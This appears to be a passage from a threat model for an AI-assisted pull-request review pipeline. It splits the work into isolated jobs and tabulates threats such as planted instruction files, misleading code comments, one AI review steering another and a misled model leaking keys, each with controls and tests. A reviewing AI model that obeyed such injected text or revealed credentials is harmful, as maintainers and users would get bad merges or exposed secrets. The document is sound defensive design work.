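1. The reading job starts automatically through `pull_request_target`. It checks out the base branch without storing credentials and fetches the diff of one recorded commit as text. The model can read and search but has no shell, and its token is read-only. A separate program adds the model key to outgoing requests.
2. The writing job runs no model. It checks the form of the findings and posts them as advice, and it can't change code or merge.
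3. The test job runs the contributor's code through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, with a read-only token and no secrets.
4. The release job starts only when a maintainer requests it. It shares no cache or folder with the other three.

The table lists the main threats that the maintainers considered, with the controls and tests they chose.

| Threat | Controls | Test | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
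| A pull request brings its own instruction file | Guidance only from the base branch | Plant a harmless instruction from an outside account | Harmful text that a maintainer has already merged |
| Misled model reveals a credential | No stored token, no shell, model key outside the agent's reach | Search the output for fake secrets | An unknown way to reach the key, which the maintainers could revoke |
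| Contributor's code takes over a runner | Code executes only in the test job | List the secrets and permissions in that job | Misuse of one temporary machine |
| Attacker reaches a release through another job | No shared cache or folder; a maintainer starts every release | Try to pass a harmless file from one job to the other | A stolen maintainer account or a malicious dependency |
| Contributor changes the code after the review | Review and merge refer to the same recorded commit | Push a new commit during a run | A maintainer who overlooks the warning |
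| Description or code comment misleads the reviewer | A second review without the contributor's text; a person reads every change | Compare reviews of known flaws with and without misleading text | Flaws that both the models and the maintainer miss |
| One AI review misleads the other | The hosted app starts only on request and can't approve | Plant a harmless request in the job's comment | Two reviews that repeat the same mistake |
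| Contributor runs up charges | Length limit, one automatic review per pull request, monthly spending cap | Submit an overlong description | Small charges, or no AI reviews until the next month |
| A maintainer's laptop runs outside code | Outside branches open only in a sandbox; no publishing key on the laptop | Look for real credentials inside the sandbox | Attacks that escape the sandbox |

The largest remaining risk is a wrong verdict. Better isolation won't remove it, because the reviewer can misjudge the code even if it reads only the text it is supposed to read. The maintainers can accept this risk if they would merge the date fix based on their own reading of the code. If they are too busy to read it, they should delay the merge, because none of the controls in the table can replace that reading.

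The maintainers should revisit the threat model whenever they update the input inventory and whenever someone gains or loses write access. A small convenience is the change most likely to undo their work. For example, giving the reading job a shell so that the reviewer can run the tests itself would put the contributor's code and the model key on the same machine again.
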